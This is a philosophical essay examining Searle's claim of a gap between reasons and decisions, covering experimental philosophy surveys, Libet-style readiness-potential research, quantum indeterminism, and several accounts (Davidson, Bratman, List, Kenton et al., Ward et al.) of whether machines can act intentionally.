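It is doubtful that an adequate causal explanation must cite sufficient causes. A doctor can explain a patient's lung cancer by forty years of smoking, although many people who smoke that long never develop it. If her explanation is adequate, an explanation by reasons might also be causal and incomplete in the same way. Then we couldn't tell from the ordinary practice of giving reasons whether an action had sufficient causes.

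### What people experience when they choose

The gap therefore depends heavily on how Searle describes experience. He says both that he *doesn't sense* his reasons as sufficient causes of his decision and that he *senses* alternatives open to him, as though these were the same. But failing to notice that a wall supports the roof is different from noticing that it doesn't. In a review of *Rationality in Action*, Douglass objects that causal sufficiency is a theoretical idea that nobody ever experiences, so it is hard to see how anyone could experience its absence. Perhaps the diner feels only that she now has to decide, or is nervous about it.

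Searle could answer that addicts do experience a desire as leaving them no choice, unlike people making ordinary decisions. But an addict who feels this way may still resist, so even feeling compelled isn't perceiving sufficient causes.

Other philosophers describe the experience differently. John Stuart Mill wrote that when we imagine having acted otherwise, we always imagine that we had known or wanted something different. His description suits compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if prior causes fully determined it. *The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey of 96 undergraduates, chosen because they had not yet studied free will and so had no theory to defend. They were asked to imagine making a tough decision and then thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two per cent said this would mean that they could have chosen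 otherwise only if something, such as their desires, had been different. Another 35 per cent chose Searle's version, that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 per cent chose neither.

In another pilot study, twelve people thought aloud as they chose among descriptions of three apartments. They made remarks like "Hardwood floors — I like that" but didn't mention anything like a self that settled an open question. Nahmias and colleagues found a similar passivity in experiments that the psychologist Honoria Wells published in 1927. Her six trained subjects, including Wells herself, chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials. One said a drink "seemed to be attracting me rather than my determining it". Subjects began to report an active self only after Wells told them to attend to something they felt was missing from their descriptions.

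People choosing an apartment have little reason to mention the gap, so their silence is weak evidence that it isn't there. The survey is better evidence, but Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, point out that it asked about hard decisions recalled from memory. Someone who says he could have chosen otherwise only if his reasons had been different may be expressing his commitment to the choice. Deery and his colleagues also doubt that the students understood the phrase "exactly the same" as philosophers do.

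Their own three online studies used the same design. Participants considered a simple choice and rated how far they agreed that it felt as if they could take either option. Those who agreed then learned about "causal completeness", the researchers' name for determinism, and had to answer questions about it correctly. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 whether determinism would conflict with what they had said. Scores above 4 mean they saw a conflict.

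| Choice | People who reached the last question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined | 27 | 4.93 |
| The same, imagined as many years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| The same, with real money | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving real money to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |
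| The same buttons, but asked about not knowing which one paid | 38 | 2.66 |

The last row is a check, because not knowing which button pays is obviously consistent with determinism, and participants mostly recognised this. In every other row, they tended to say that if determinism were true, the choice couldn't be as it had seemed. Deery and colleagues conclude that Searle's description of the experience is right.

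*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a review in Frontiers in Psychology, finds three weaknesses in these studies. First, participants had just read about determinism when they recalled how the choice had felt, and this may have influenced the memory. Second, they could pass a true-or-false test without understanding determinism well. When Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues questioned people who had passed a test of this kind, about 95 per cent agreed with at least one statement that wrongly implied that determinism makes our beliefs and desires powerless. Third, the check with the buttons asked about uncertainty over which option pays, but some compatibilists say that options feel open because we don't yet know which one we will *choose*.

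The wording may also matter. In the studies of charities and buttons, participants read that under determinism a decision had to happen, and soon afterwards judged whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently" under determinism. The sled study instead asked whether there was something mistaken about how the choice had felt, or about a later claim to have had a choice. It produced the two lowest of the scores that indicated a conflict, though Deery and colleagues rightly point out that even these were significantly above the midpoint.

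Once people have had determinism explained to them, most judge that it conflicts with how choosing feels. Their judgement about the experience could be sound even if the experience itself is vaguer than Searle says. The review also suggests there may be no single experience to describe. Choosing may feel different to different people, or to one person on different occasions, and philosophers' theories may affect what they find when they introspect.

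### A determined brain or an undetermined one

For the rest of his argument, Searle assumes that the gap is real at the level of psychology, meaning that a person's beliefs, desires and other conscious reasons are often not enough to determine what she does. He admits that he hasn't refuted those who deny this, and then asks what the brain would have to be like for this to be true.

Searle's example is the judgement of Paris from Greek myth. Paris has to award a golden apple to one of three goddesses, and each offers him a bribe. Hera would make him ruler of Europe and Asia, Athena would lead the Trojans to victory over the Greeks, and Aphrodite would give him the most beautiful woman in the world. Searle supposes that Paris starts to deliberate at time t1 and begins to hand the apple to Aphrodite at t2, and that no new information reaches his brain in between. Just before t2, Paris's brain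 sends the signals that make his arm move. Searle asks whether the whole state of Paris's brain at t1 was enough to fix its state at t2.

On one hypothesis, each state of Paris's neurons was sufficient for the next, so although he experienced a choice among three goddesses, only one outcome was possible. Searle thinks most neurobiologists would probably accept this hypothesis. He compares it to building a conscious robot that experiences the gap, but whose every state is fixed by its earlier states and its inputs.

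Searle objects that if the brain is determined, the experience of the gap is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on what happens. When a man in a blue shirt knocks over a glass, the blueness of the shirt does nothing to the glass, and Paris's experience of weighing open alternatives would be equally irrelevant to his choice. Searle finds this hard to reconcile with evolution. Conscious decision-making requires a large supply of blood to the brain and a long upbringing for the young, and he thinks it would be astonishing if something that uses so many biological resources contributed nothing to survival.

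The objection confuses deliberating with being undetermined. Even if Paris's choice is determined, he still compares the three bribes, and he would have chosen Hera if he had cared more about power. His deliberation therefore makes a difference, and evolution could favour it. Searle's own account of the wheel allows a feature of a system to have effects even when the system's parts completely determine that feature. Only the impression that several outcomes were possible in exactly the same circumstances would be false. There may have been no selection pressure against that impression, or it may just be how deliberation feels to someone who doesn't yet know its result.

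On the other hypothesis, the state of Paris's brain at t1 wasn't sufficient for its state at t2. His neurons still fixed his conscious state at each moment, but only features of the whole system, in particular a conscious self acting on reasons, can explain how one moment led to the next. For this to be true, the brain would have to meet three conditions. Its conscious states would have to be able to move the body. It would have to produce a self that could make rational decisions and carry them out. And this self would have to decide without sufficient causes, yet in a way that its reasons explain. Searle considers the last condition the hardest, and suggests that trying to build a robot that meets all three would be an unpromising project.

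### Libet's experiments

Some people think neuroscientists have found evidence that the brain is deterministic. In the 1960s, researchers discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity recorded from the scalp before a voluntary movement. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet later compared its timing with people's awareness of wanting to move. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* describes how six participants repeatedly flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, while watching a clock that completed a turn every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported the clock's position when they first became aware of wanting to move. Over forty trials, the readiness potential began on average 500 to 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported awareness. Many readers concluded that the brain decides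 to move before the person is aware of the decision.

Searle disagrees. He argues that participants in Libet's experiment had already formed a conscious intention to move at some point, because the experimenter had asked them to, so it isn't surprising that their brains got ready. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the awareness of exactly when to move comes late, not the decision to move. Searle adds that the readiness potential can't be a sufficient cause of the movement, since Libet himself accepted that people could still veto the movement. He also doubts that we can learn much from button presses about choices like Churchill's decision in 1940 to go on fighting Germany.

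He is right that the experiment doesn't establish determinism. But the possibility of a veto doesn't count against determinism, because the veto could also have sufficient causes. The experiment also reveals little about the gap between reasons and decision, since nobody has a reason to flex a wrist at one moment and not the next. Libet himself distinguished deciding to "act now" from deliberating about what to do. Later experiments by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues gave people two options, such as a left and a right button, but no reason to choose one over the other.

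More recent work questions whether the readiness potential reflects an unconscious decision. Aaron Schurger argues in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* that it results largely from random fluctuation. In his model, brain activity drifts up and down, with each value tending to be close to the one before, and a movement begins when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them backwards from there. Every recording ends at the threshold, and values shortly before the end tend to be close to it, so the average rises smoothly towards the movement. This rise looks like preparation even if no decision to move had occurred when it began.

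*Probing for intentions* notes that this model accounts for both the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait before moving, and reports that the early part of the signal doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait with people who skipped on instruction, and measured how much the brain recordings varied from trial to trial. The variability fell before the skips that people timed themselves, as one would expect if the activity included some regular preparation as well as noise.

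If Schurger is right, Libet's results don't show that the brain decides before the person does, but they don't support Searle's gap either. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* observes that Schurger's model leaves room for a conscious decision to play some part, but that it is unclear what the decision would contribute if chance determines when the activity crosses the threshold. The fluctuations are "random" only in the sense that the model doesn't predict them, and they could still have sufficient causes that nobody has measured.

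### From quantum randomness to decisions

Physics does provide a reason to doubt that every event has sufficient causes. According to quantum mechanics as Searle understands it, the same causes can have different effects on different occasions. If every particle were put back exactly where it was at the Big Bang, the history of the universe could turn out differently. Searle uses this to draw a conclusion about consciousness:

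1. All indeterminism in nature is quantum indeterminism.
2. Consciousness is a feature of nature that manifests indeterminism.
3. So consciousness manifests quantum indeterminism.

The argument is valid, but its second premise can't be a reason to think the brain is undetermined, because the premise is true only if the brain is undetermined. The argument shows what else we would have to accept if the brain were. For example, if Searle is right, ordinary neurobiology could never fully explain voluntary consciousness, because its explanations don't appeal to quantum mechanics.

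Searle had long thought that quantum mechanics couldn't help explain free will, because a random event isn't a free action. If Paris's arm moved towards Aphrodite because of a random event in one of his neurons, he wouldn't have chosen her. In his later work, Searle suspects that this objection commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. A neuron may fire forty times a second, but it doesn't follow that the whole brain does. Likewise, Searle argues, random events among particles needn't produce random decisions. Conscious deliberation might inherit the particles' lack of sufficient causes without inheriting their randomness.

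Searle is right that random particles don't imply random decisions, but this removes only one argument against his proposal. His own example of a whole that isn't random is a baseball, whose quantum fluctuations cancel out so thoroughly that Newton's laws predict its path. The baseball loses its randomness *because* it loses almost all its indeterminism. Searle needs a system that loses its randomness but keeps its indeterminism, and his only example is the conscious decisions he is trying to explain.

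Quantum effects might also cancel out in the brain. Mele, in his review of *Freedom and Neurobiology*, quotes David Hodgson as saying that in systems as "hot, wet, and massive" as neurons these effects quickly disappear, leaving the brain deterministic for all practical purposes. Libet was among those who denied that anyone knows this. Searle replies to Habermas that the effects cancel out in some systems, that neuroscientists treat the brain as deterministic for reasons of method, and that nobody yet knows whether it is. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims the matter is settled, but it leaves Searle without evidence that quantum events affect any decision, let alone in the right way.

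Searle doesn't claim to have such evidence. In his 2001 essay, he says that if he had to bet, he would favour the view that the brain is deterministic, which is simpler and fits better with the rest of biology, although he finds its consequences literally incredible. When he gave the lecture in London, an audience member asked whether he would accept determinism if it turned out to be true. Searle replied that this amounted to asking whether he would freely and rationally decide to accept that there are no free and rational decisions. In 2007 he wrote that he didn't believe free will was an illusion, but didn't know whether it was.

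By the Palermo lecture of 2010, Searle thought it "overwhelmingly likely that determinism is true and free will is false", given what we know about how the world works. He called it "an extremely unlikely prospect" that conscious decisions could inherit quantum indeterminacy without becoming random. He said the proposal replaces one mystery with three, because it explains free will by consciousness and consciousness by quantum mechanics. The undetermined brain is therefore his account of what would have to be true for the experience of the gap not to mislead us, rather than his theory of how people decide.

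### Control and compatibilism

Searle's proposal is incomplete even as a description of what would have to be true. In *Free Will from Neurobiology?*, Gualtiero Piccinini objects that Searle does not explain in his essay how randomness among particles is consistent with a self that causes actions without being either determined or random, or why that sort of causing would amount to free will.

The difficulty becomes clear if we imagine two men exactly like Paris at t1, down to the last particle. If the brain is undetermined, one could give the apple to Aphrodite and the other to Athena. Each would act on a reason, the first on his desire for Helen and the second on his desire for victory. But until they diverged, both men had both desires, to the same degree, and had thought about them in the same way, so nothing about either man before then explains why he acted on one desire and not the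 other. Searle would say that the self made one reason effective, and that every explanation has to stop somewhere. But this explanation stops before it shows what the self contributes, and if nothing in the two men accounts for the difference between their choices, that difference looks like luck.

Mele sees the same view, with the same difficulties, in the philosopher Robert Kane's work, and thinks that Searle's lecture adds nothing to Kane's 1996 book. Kane locates free will in choices where a person feels torn, and suggests that this uncertainty reflects an indeterminacy in the brain. This gives indeterminism a definite place, but the studies that Nahmias and colleagues review suggest that such choices are an odd place to locate free will. When the psychologist Malcolm Westcott asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation, they gave the lowest rating to deciding between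 two important and apparently equal options. They felt freer when working towards a long-term goal or exercising a skill.

These findings suit compatibilists, who say that people act freely when their own character and reasoning determine what they do, rather than a threat or a compulsion. On this view, the diner can order freely even if her preference for veal made the outcome certain. In *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Searle defines free will as the absence of sufficient causes for some actions, which makes it incompatible with determinism, but he doesn't argue against compatibilism. Mele complains that this definition simply excludes compatibilism, whereas Kane at least tries to show that compatibilism is unacceptable.

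Searle replies in the Palermo lecture that compatibilism answers a different question from his. He admits that a determined action can be free in an ordinary sense of the word. People who march with signs that read "FREEDOM NOW", for example, want fewer government restrictions, not an end to the laws of causation. But he is asking whether a person could have done something else given all the same causes, which he takes to be a question about how the world is, not about how to use a word.

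Searle's question is legitimate, and a neuroscientist might one day answer it, but the answer alone wouldn't tell us whether anyone is free. Mele asks whether, if the brain turned out to be deterministic, we should conclude that nobody has free will or take another look at compatibilism. The answer depends partly on what the experience of choosing represents. If the diner's experience represents that she could order the pork with exactly the same desires and thoughts, it would be an illusion if her brain were deterministic. If it represents only that she could order the pork if she wanted to, as most of the students in the 2004 survey would say, it could be accurate even if her brain had already determined that she would order the veal.

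## What would make a machine's behaviour intentional

### Searle's account of intention

Searle worked out his theory of intention by the early 1980s, well before he wrote about the gap, and it doesn't depend on the gap. The theory says that an action has a mental part and a physical part, and that one occasionally occurs without the other. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated a patient's motor cortex, the patient's arm or leg moved, and the surprised patient would say that Penfield had done it. The psychologist William James described the opposite case. A patient with no feeling in his arm tried to raise it in a dark room while someone held it at his side. He thought he had raised it, and was surprised to learn that it hadn't moved.

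The mental part is the intention, which represents the movement and, Searle adds, must also cause it. Suppose I intend to raise my arm, and at that moment Penfield's electrode raises it. My arm has gone up, as I wanted, but I haven't carried out my intention. Searle calls it "intentional causation" when a mental state causes what it represents.

He also distinguishes prior intentions from intentions in action. Someone who decides at breakfast to walk to Hyde Park has a prior intention. As she walks, she has an intention in action, which guides her steps. In conversation people usually have only intentions in action, because they don't plan each remark. The intention in action also determines what a person is doing on purpose. The walk may take her slightly closer to Patagonia and wear out her shoes, but she isn't trying to do either.

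The man in the Chinese room also has intentions. He intends to hand over a certain squiggle. The squiggle means that the customer left without eating, but he doesn't intend to tell anyone that, because he doesn't know what it means. So a person's lack of understanding limits what he can intend.

This theory allows intentions to have sufficient causes, so a fully determined machine could have intentions if some of its states represented its own movements and caused them. Searle would reply that a computer's states represent things only because we interpret them that way. That objection concerns where the states get their content, and it would apply equally to an undetermined machine.

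### The gap as a criterion

The gap can't be necessary for intentionality in general. Searle finds no gap in perception, but the experience of seeing a tree still has intentionality because it is about the tree.

The gap isn't sufficient for understanding either. The operator in the Chinese room could stop at any step, and his decisions lack sufficient causes if anyone's do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He would also understand English just as well if all his decisions were determined. Combining Searle's two proposals therefore doesn't produce a criterion of understanding that neither could supply alone.

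A person can act intentionally without experiencing the gap. Searle thinks that a sense of alternatives is part of the normal experience of action, but he also says that people in the grip of an addiction don't experience the gap. An addict who borrows money, crosses the city and waits an hour for his dealer is certainly doing these things on purpose, even though he may not be free.

That leaves free rational action, on which Searle's view is less settled than it looks. Douglass quotes his definition of rationality in action, roughly the ability of a conscious self to coordinate its intentional states so that it acts better than it would at random, by instinct or on impulse. The definition includes nothing about missing causes, yet Searle also holds that rationality and the gap occur in the same cases. Douglass objects that if the gap turned out to be an illusion, nobody would ever have been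 rational. That would be strange, because a traveller who compares fares and buys the cheapest ticket has coordinated her beliefs and desires whether or not her brain is deterministic. So the gap is at most a condition of being *free*, in Searle's sense.

Searle's remarks about robots fit this conclusion. In the 1980s he said that nobody would call an unconscious robot free, however random its behaviour, but that the question would be open for a conscious one. His later essay describes two conscious robots, one determined and one not. He says that ordinary AI programs already give us a model of the determined robot, because they compute an answer from the input and the state of the system. Both robots would have a unified field of consciousness and the experience of deliberating and starting to act, but in the determined robot, he says, rational agency would be an illusion. He doesn't say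 that this robot would lack beliefs or intentions, and it would be hard for him to say so, because he thinks our own brains may well be deterministic and doesn't doubt that we have beliefs and intentions.

### Three ways to choose

A simple program shows how little the absence of sufficient causes contributes. The program has to decide whether to send a reminder now or wait until morning. It considers how urgent the matter is and how late it is, and gives sending a score of 2 and waiting a score of 1. A standard formula called softmax turns such scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

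P(send) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73

The probability of waiting is the remaining 0.27. Now suppose that engineers build three versions of the program.

- The *maximiser* ignores the probabilities and takes the option with the higher score, so it always sends.
- The *pseudorandom* version uses a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. If the next number is below 0.73, the program sends the reminder. With the same seed it would always make the same choice.
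- The *quantum* version gets its number from a device that measures a quantum event. If quantum mechanics is as Searle understands it, nothing that happened beforehand was enough to fix the number.

All three versions weigh the same considerations in the same way, but only the quantum version lacks sufficient causes. Even over thousands of runs, nobody could tell it apart from the pseudorandom version by its choices. If the gap were enough for free rational action, an engineer could create such action by replacing one component that has nothing to do with the program's reasons. The replacement wouldn't give the program more control either. When the quantum version waits until morning, it goes against its own scores because of an event in a measuring device. Searle accepts, as *Free Will from Neurobiology?* notes, that acting randomly isn't acting freely.

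A defender of the gap can fairly answer that none of these programs, including the quantum version, is a conscious self acting on reasons. Searle requires that such a self make its decisions in the gap, and that its reasons explain them. But requiring consciousness and reasons already excludes all three programs, so also requiring the absence of sufficient causes excludes nothing further.

We would have to give each program a conscious self to find out what indeterminism adds. The maximiser would then send the reminder because it judged this to be better, and it would know why it had done so. The defender would have to say that the maximiser wasn't free, though it follows its reasons more reliably than the others. Some incompatibilists will accept that, but it gives them no ground for denying that the maximiser *intended* to send the reminder. The defender might add that a real self closes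 the gap itself, rather than a random event closing it, but Searle has no account of how the self does so.

The gap criterion therefore relies on consciousness and on what it is to act for a reason. Several philosophical accounts of acting for a reason don't require indeterminism.

### Reasons as causes

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Suppose he also wanted to let a neighbour know he was home, and flipping the switch would do that equally well. Davidson asked what makes it true that the man acted for the first reason and not the second. His answer was that the desire for light caused the man to flip the switch. Searle says that an explanation by reasons has the form "a self did A, and in doing A acted on reason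 R", but this assumes the relation that Davidson was trying to explain.

Searle thinks that weakness of will counts against theories of this kind. For example, someone might decide that she ought to stop after one glass of wine, then drink a second. According to Douglass, Searle opposes a view associated with Davidson, on which such a person can't have unconditionally judged that she should stop. Searle replies that weakness of will is "as common as wine in France", and that it happens because of the gap between judgement and action, since no judgement guarantees that the person will act on it.

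The pseudorandom program shows that this last step doesn't follow. It sometimes waits even when it has scored sending higher than waiting, though everything it does has sufficient causes. The program isn't weak-willed, because nothing tempts it, but it does show that a judgement can fail to guarantee an action in a completely determined system. Such a failure is therefore not evidence of a gap in the causes.

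A more serious problem, which Davidson raised himself, is that a desire and a belief can cause the movement they would justify without making it intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused him to loosen his grip, but he didn't do it on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

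Searle can answer Davidson's case by saying that the climber had no intention in action, since he never set about letting go. But the deviation can also come later. Suppose the climber does set about letting go, and his horror at what he is doing makes his fingers open before he opens them. His intention in action has then caused the movement it represents, but again in the wrong way. So Searle's condition still needs an account of which causal routes make a movement intentional.

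### Intentions as plans

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. A woman may want to spend Saturday in Oxford and also want to spend it in Cambridge, but if she knows she can't do both, it would be irrational for her to *intend* both. Once she intends to go to Oxford, she treats the question as settled unless something important changes. She looks up the trains and turns down lunch in London, and her friend in Oxford can rely on her to come. For Bratman, intentions are parts of larger plans, and they are useful because they are stable and help people coordinate their actions with each other and with other people's actions.

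We can test a machine for states that behave in this way. The scores in the reminder program don't qualify, because the program uses them once and discards them. Suppose instead that it stored the decision to send the reminder at nine and reserved the time. It would keep to this plan if the scores changed slightly, but cancel if the recipient replied first. That state would serve many of the functions of an intention, even in a deterministic machine.

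Searle's own explanation of why people form prior intentions is similar. In a passage that Douglass quotes, Searle says that they let us regulate our behaviour and satisfy more of our long-range goals. A plan serves this purpose better the more reliably it leads to action, so prior intentions are less useful if the gap allows people to abandon a decision at any moment for no further reason.

The planning theory fits spontaneous acts less well, since someone who swats at a wasp does so on purpose without a plan. It may also seem to attribute intentions too widely. Calendar software stores appointments and rejects double bookings, but nobody thinks it intends to visit the dentist. Bratman could reply that the calendar doesn't work out how to get to the dentist or do anything to get there. This answers the calendar example, but not the case of software that also books the taxi. If we still deny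 that such software intends the visit, we must be relying on something other than the role of plans, such as a doubt that any of its states is really about a dentist.

### Choice at the level of the agent

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) tries to keep the open alternatives that Searle wants without giving up deterministic causes. He sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action to choose from, and its intentional states must make the difference to what it does. For example, my intention to vote yes makes the difference to my raising my arm if I wouldn't have raised it without that intention and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances.

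List argues that what is possible for a system depends on how finely we describe it. If we describe the pseudorandom program only by its scores, 2 and 1, both options are open, because some seeds lead to sending and others to waiting. If we add the seed, only one option remains. List thinks the coarser description is the right one for questions about agency. A system can therefore have real alternatives even though its algorithm is deterministic.

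Searle describes a determined brain, in which a person's psychological states leave the outcome open but her neurons fix it. He thinks her freedom would be an illusion. List thinks it is a mistake to look for her freedom in the neurons. Searle and List could therefore agree on every fact about a brain or a machine and still disagree about whether the person or machine was free.

The maximiser is a harder case for List. Even if we describe it only by its scores, it is certain to send the reminder. List says that a predictable choice can still be free. For example, he always orders a drink without alcohol, but he says he could order one with it. He could add that we explain the maximiser's choice by comparing two options, and so assume that it had both. But an explanation can include an option that isn't possible given the system's current state. If an option counts as an alternative just because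 it is part of the explanation, then even the simplest maximising program has alternatives. If the option must also be possible given the program's scores, then List seems to lack an alternative too, once we include his dislike of alcohol in the description.

List recognises that his conditions for free will might include too many machines. A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that an objective function ranks highest, which looks like choosing. He excludes it because we can explain its behaviour equally well by describing a mechanism that goes from each position to a fixed next one. He excludes the thermostat for the same reason. In his view, we should ascribe free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. This reasoning excludes the thermostat, but the chess computer is a more doubtful case, because chess has far too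 many positions for anyone to write out all the fixed moves. List acknowledges that if we have to mention the objective function to state the rule for these moves, we may not have eliminated choice from the description.

He treats the usefulness of such explanations as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. His criterion is the three conditions, which do not include consciousness. Free will would belong to the agent that the computer implements rather than to the physical device, just as we ascribe free will to people and not to their brains.

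List doesn't claim that any existing AI system has free will. Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on large language models do have it, in a "functional" sense. List is sympathetic to the argument but dislikes the label "functional", because it suggests there is a superior, physical kind that machines lack. Sven Nyholm is more sceptical about machine agency and says we should see machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them. List answers that a system might be an agent only while it is working on a task, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant.

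### Adapting to different consequences

Computer scientists have proposed definitions that experiments can test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

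Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, its chance of reaching the cheese is only 0.30, so it heads right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, the mouse will head left once it has learned this. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should also learn to head left.

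We can find out the mouse's goal by breaking some of these connections. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice. So it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify a system's decisions and goals. They proved that the algorithm identifies all of them correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always maximise their expected utility. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm finds ideal agents where there are any, but not that everything it picks out has intentions.

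On this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. If we connect it to a machine that cools the room, it will keep switching the machine on whenever the room is too cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have designed it differently if they had known the machine would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most programs that learn by trial and reward. After training, the program's policy is frozen and can't adapt to new consequences, so they consider the whole training process to be the agent.

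It seems too strict to say that a robot's behaviour is intentional only if the robot could learn to cope with reversed wheels. If a robot fetches a cup and steers around a chair that someone has just moved, its behaviour is directed at the cup, whereas a thermostat's behaviour isn't directed at anything so definite. It would be odd to say that the robot wasn't trying to fetch the cup only because it couldn't learn to adapt in that way.

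### Which outcomes an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what would happen if an agent could get an outcome anyway. An agent intends an outcome *o* of its action *a* if there is some other action *a′* that would have been at least as good for it, had *a′* been guaranteed to bring about *o* too:

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with *o* guaranteed

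In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4. Burning the garage gains him 6, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, more than the 6 from burning it, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

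The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone. It identifies what they intend as the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good if it produced them too. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, someone who gives to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction would also count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter.

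Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intends an outcome in this sense, its decision caused the outcome according to its own model of the world. A video service that tries to keep people watching therefore doesn't intend for a user to fall asleep with the app running. The definition doesn't include the gap. Ward and colleagues represent a random choice as a fixed rule with a private random number as one of its inputs, so the pseudorandom and quantum versions of the reminder program would have the same intentions.

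It is hard to find out what a machine believes or values, so they also give a behavioural version. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always makes the best choice and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They then apply the behavioural version to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and ran on to the end. So the program hadn't intended to get the coin, although it had repeatedly reached it. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour.

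The results for the language model GPT-4 are less convincing. When a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended an ambulance to be on its way. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 would have intended to teach the user to make explosives. Much more likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Ward and colleagues present this as a result of applying their definition naively, and accept that under its behavioural version a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions.

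If a system intends an outcome when guaranteeing that outcome would change its behaviour, then a thermostat may have intentions. It turns off the heat when someone lights a fire that is sure to keep the room warm, so it seems to have intended the room to be warm. The thermostat followed the same rule throughout and only its input changed, but this doesn't distinguish it from GPT-4, which was also running the same program on a different input when the user mentioned the ambulance.

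These definitions do help with deviant causal chains. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that Louis didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. That explanation fails if Louis recognises his uncle and the excitement makes his hands jerk the wheel. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, though, the jerk wasn't a decision, because it wouldn't have been different if its consequences had been. Louis's hands would have jerked the same way if his uncle had been standing on the other side of the road.

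This answer is better than requiring only that an intention cause the movement "in the right way", but it isn't complete. A surgeon could read Louis's plan from his brain and move his arms with electrodes to carry it out. The movements would adapt to wherever the uncle was standing, but Louis could still say, as Penfield's patients did, that someone else had moved his arms.

### The other test cases

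A dog that scratches at the door to go out meets most of these conditions. Its desire to go out makes it scratch, and if scratching stops working, it may learn to bark instead. It is less clear whether the dog has plans in Bratman's sense. Searle thinks some animals share our rationality, and Douglass asks whether those animals also have gaps. We can see that the dog is scratching on purpose without knowing the answer, or anything about quantum events in its brain.

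In the Chinese room, the operator's intentions concern symbols and rules, but the whole system might still behave as if it had intentions of its own. Suppose it keeps recommending restaurants to someone who says in Chinese that she is hungry, and stops when she says she has eaten. This change comes from the program, since the operator would have followed any other rule just as willingly. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the system intended her to eat. But we can describe the outcome as her eating only because *we* know what the symbols mean, so the test doesn't show that the system has a state about eating.

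The robot is the strongest artificial case. It acts on things it detects with its camera, and engineers could also enable it to store plans and learn when its movements have new effects. It would then satisfy the planning theory's tests and Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency. Searle would still deny that it has intentions, because he thinks its states have no content of their own and that it isn't conscious. Giving it a quantum random number generator wouldn't answer either objection.

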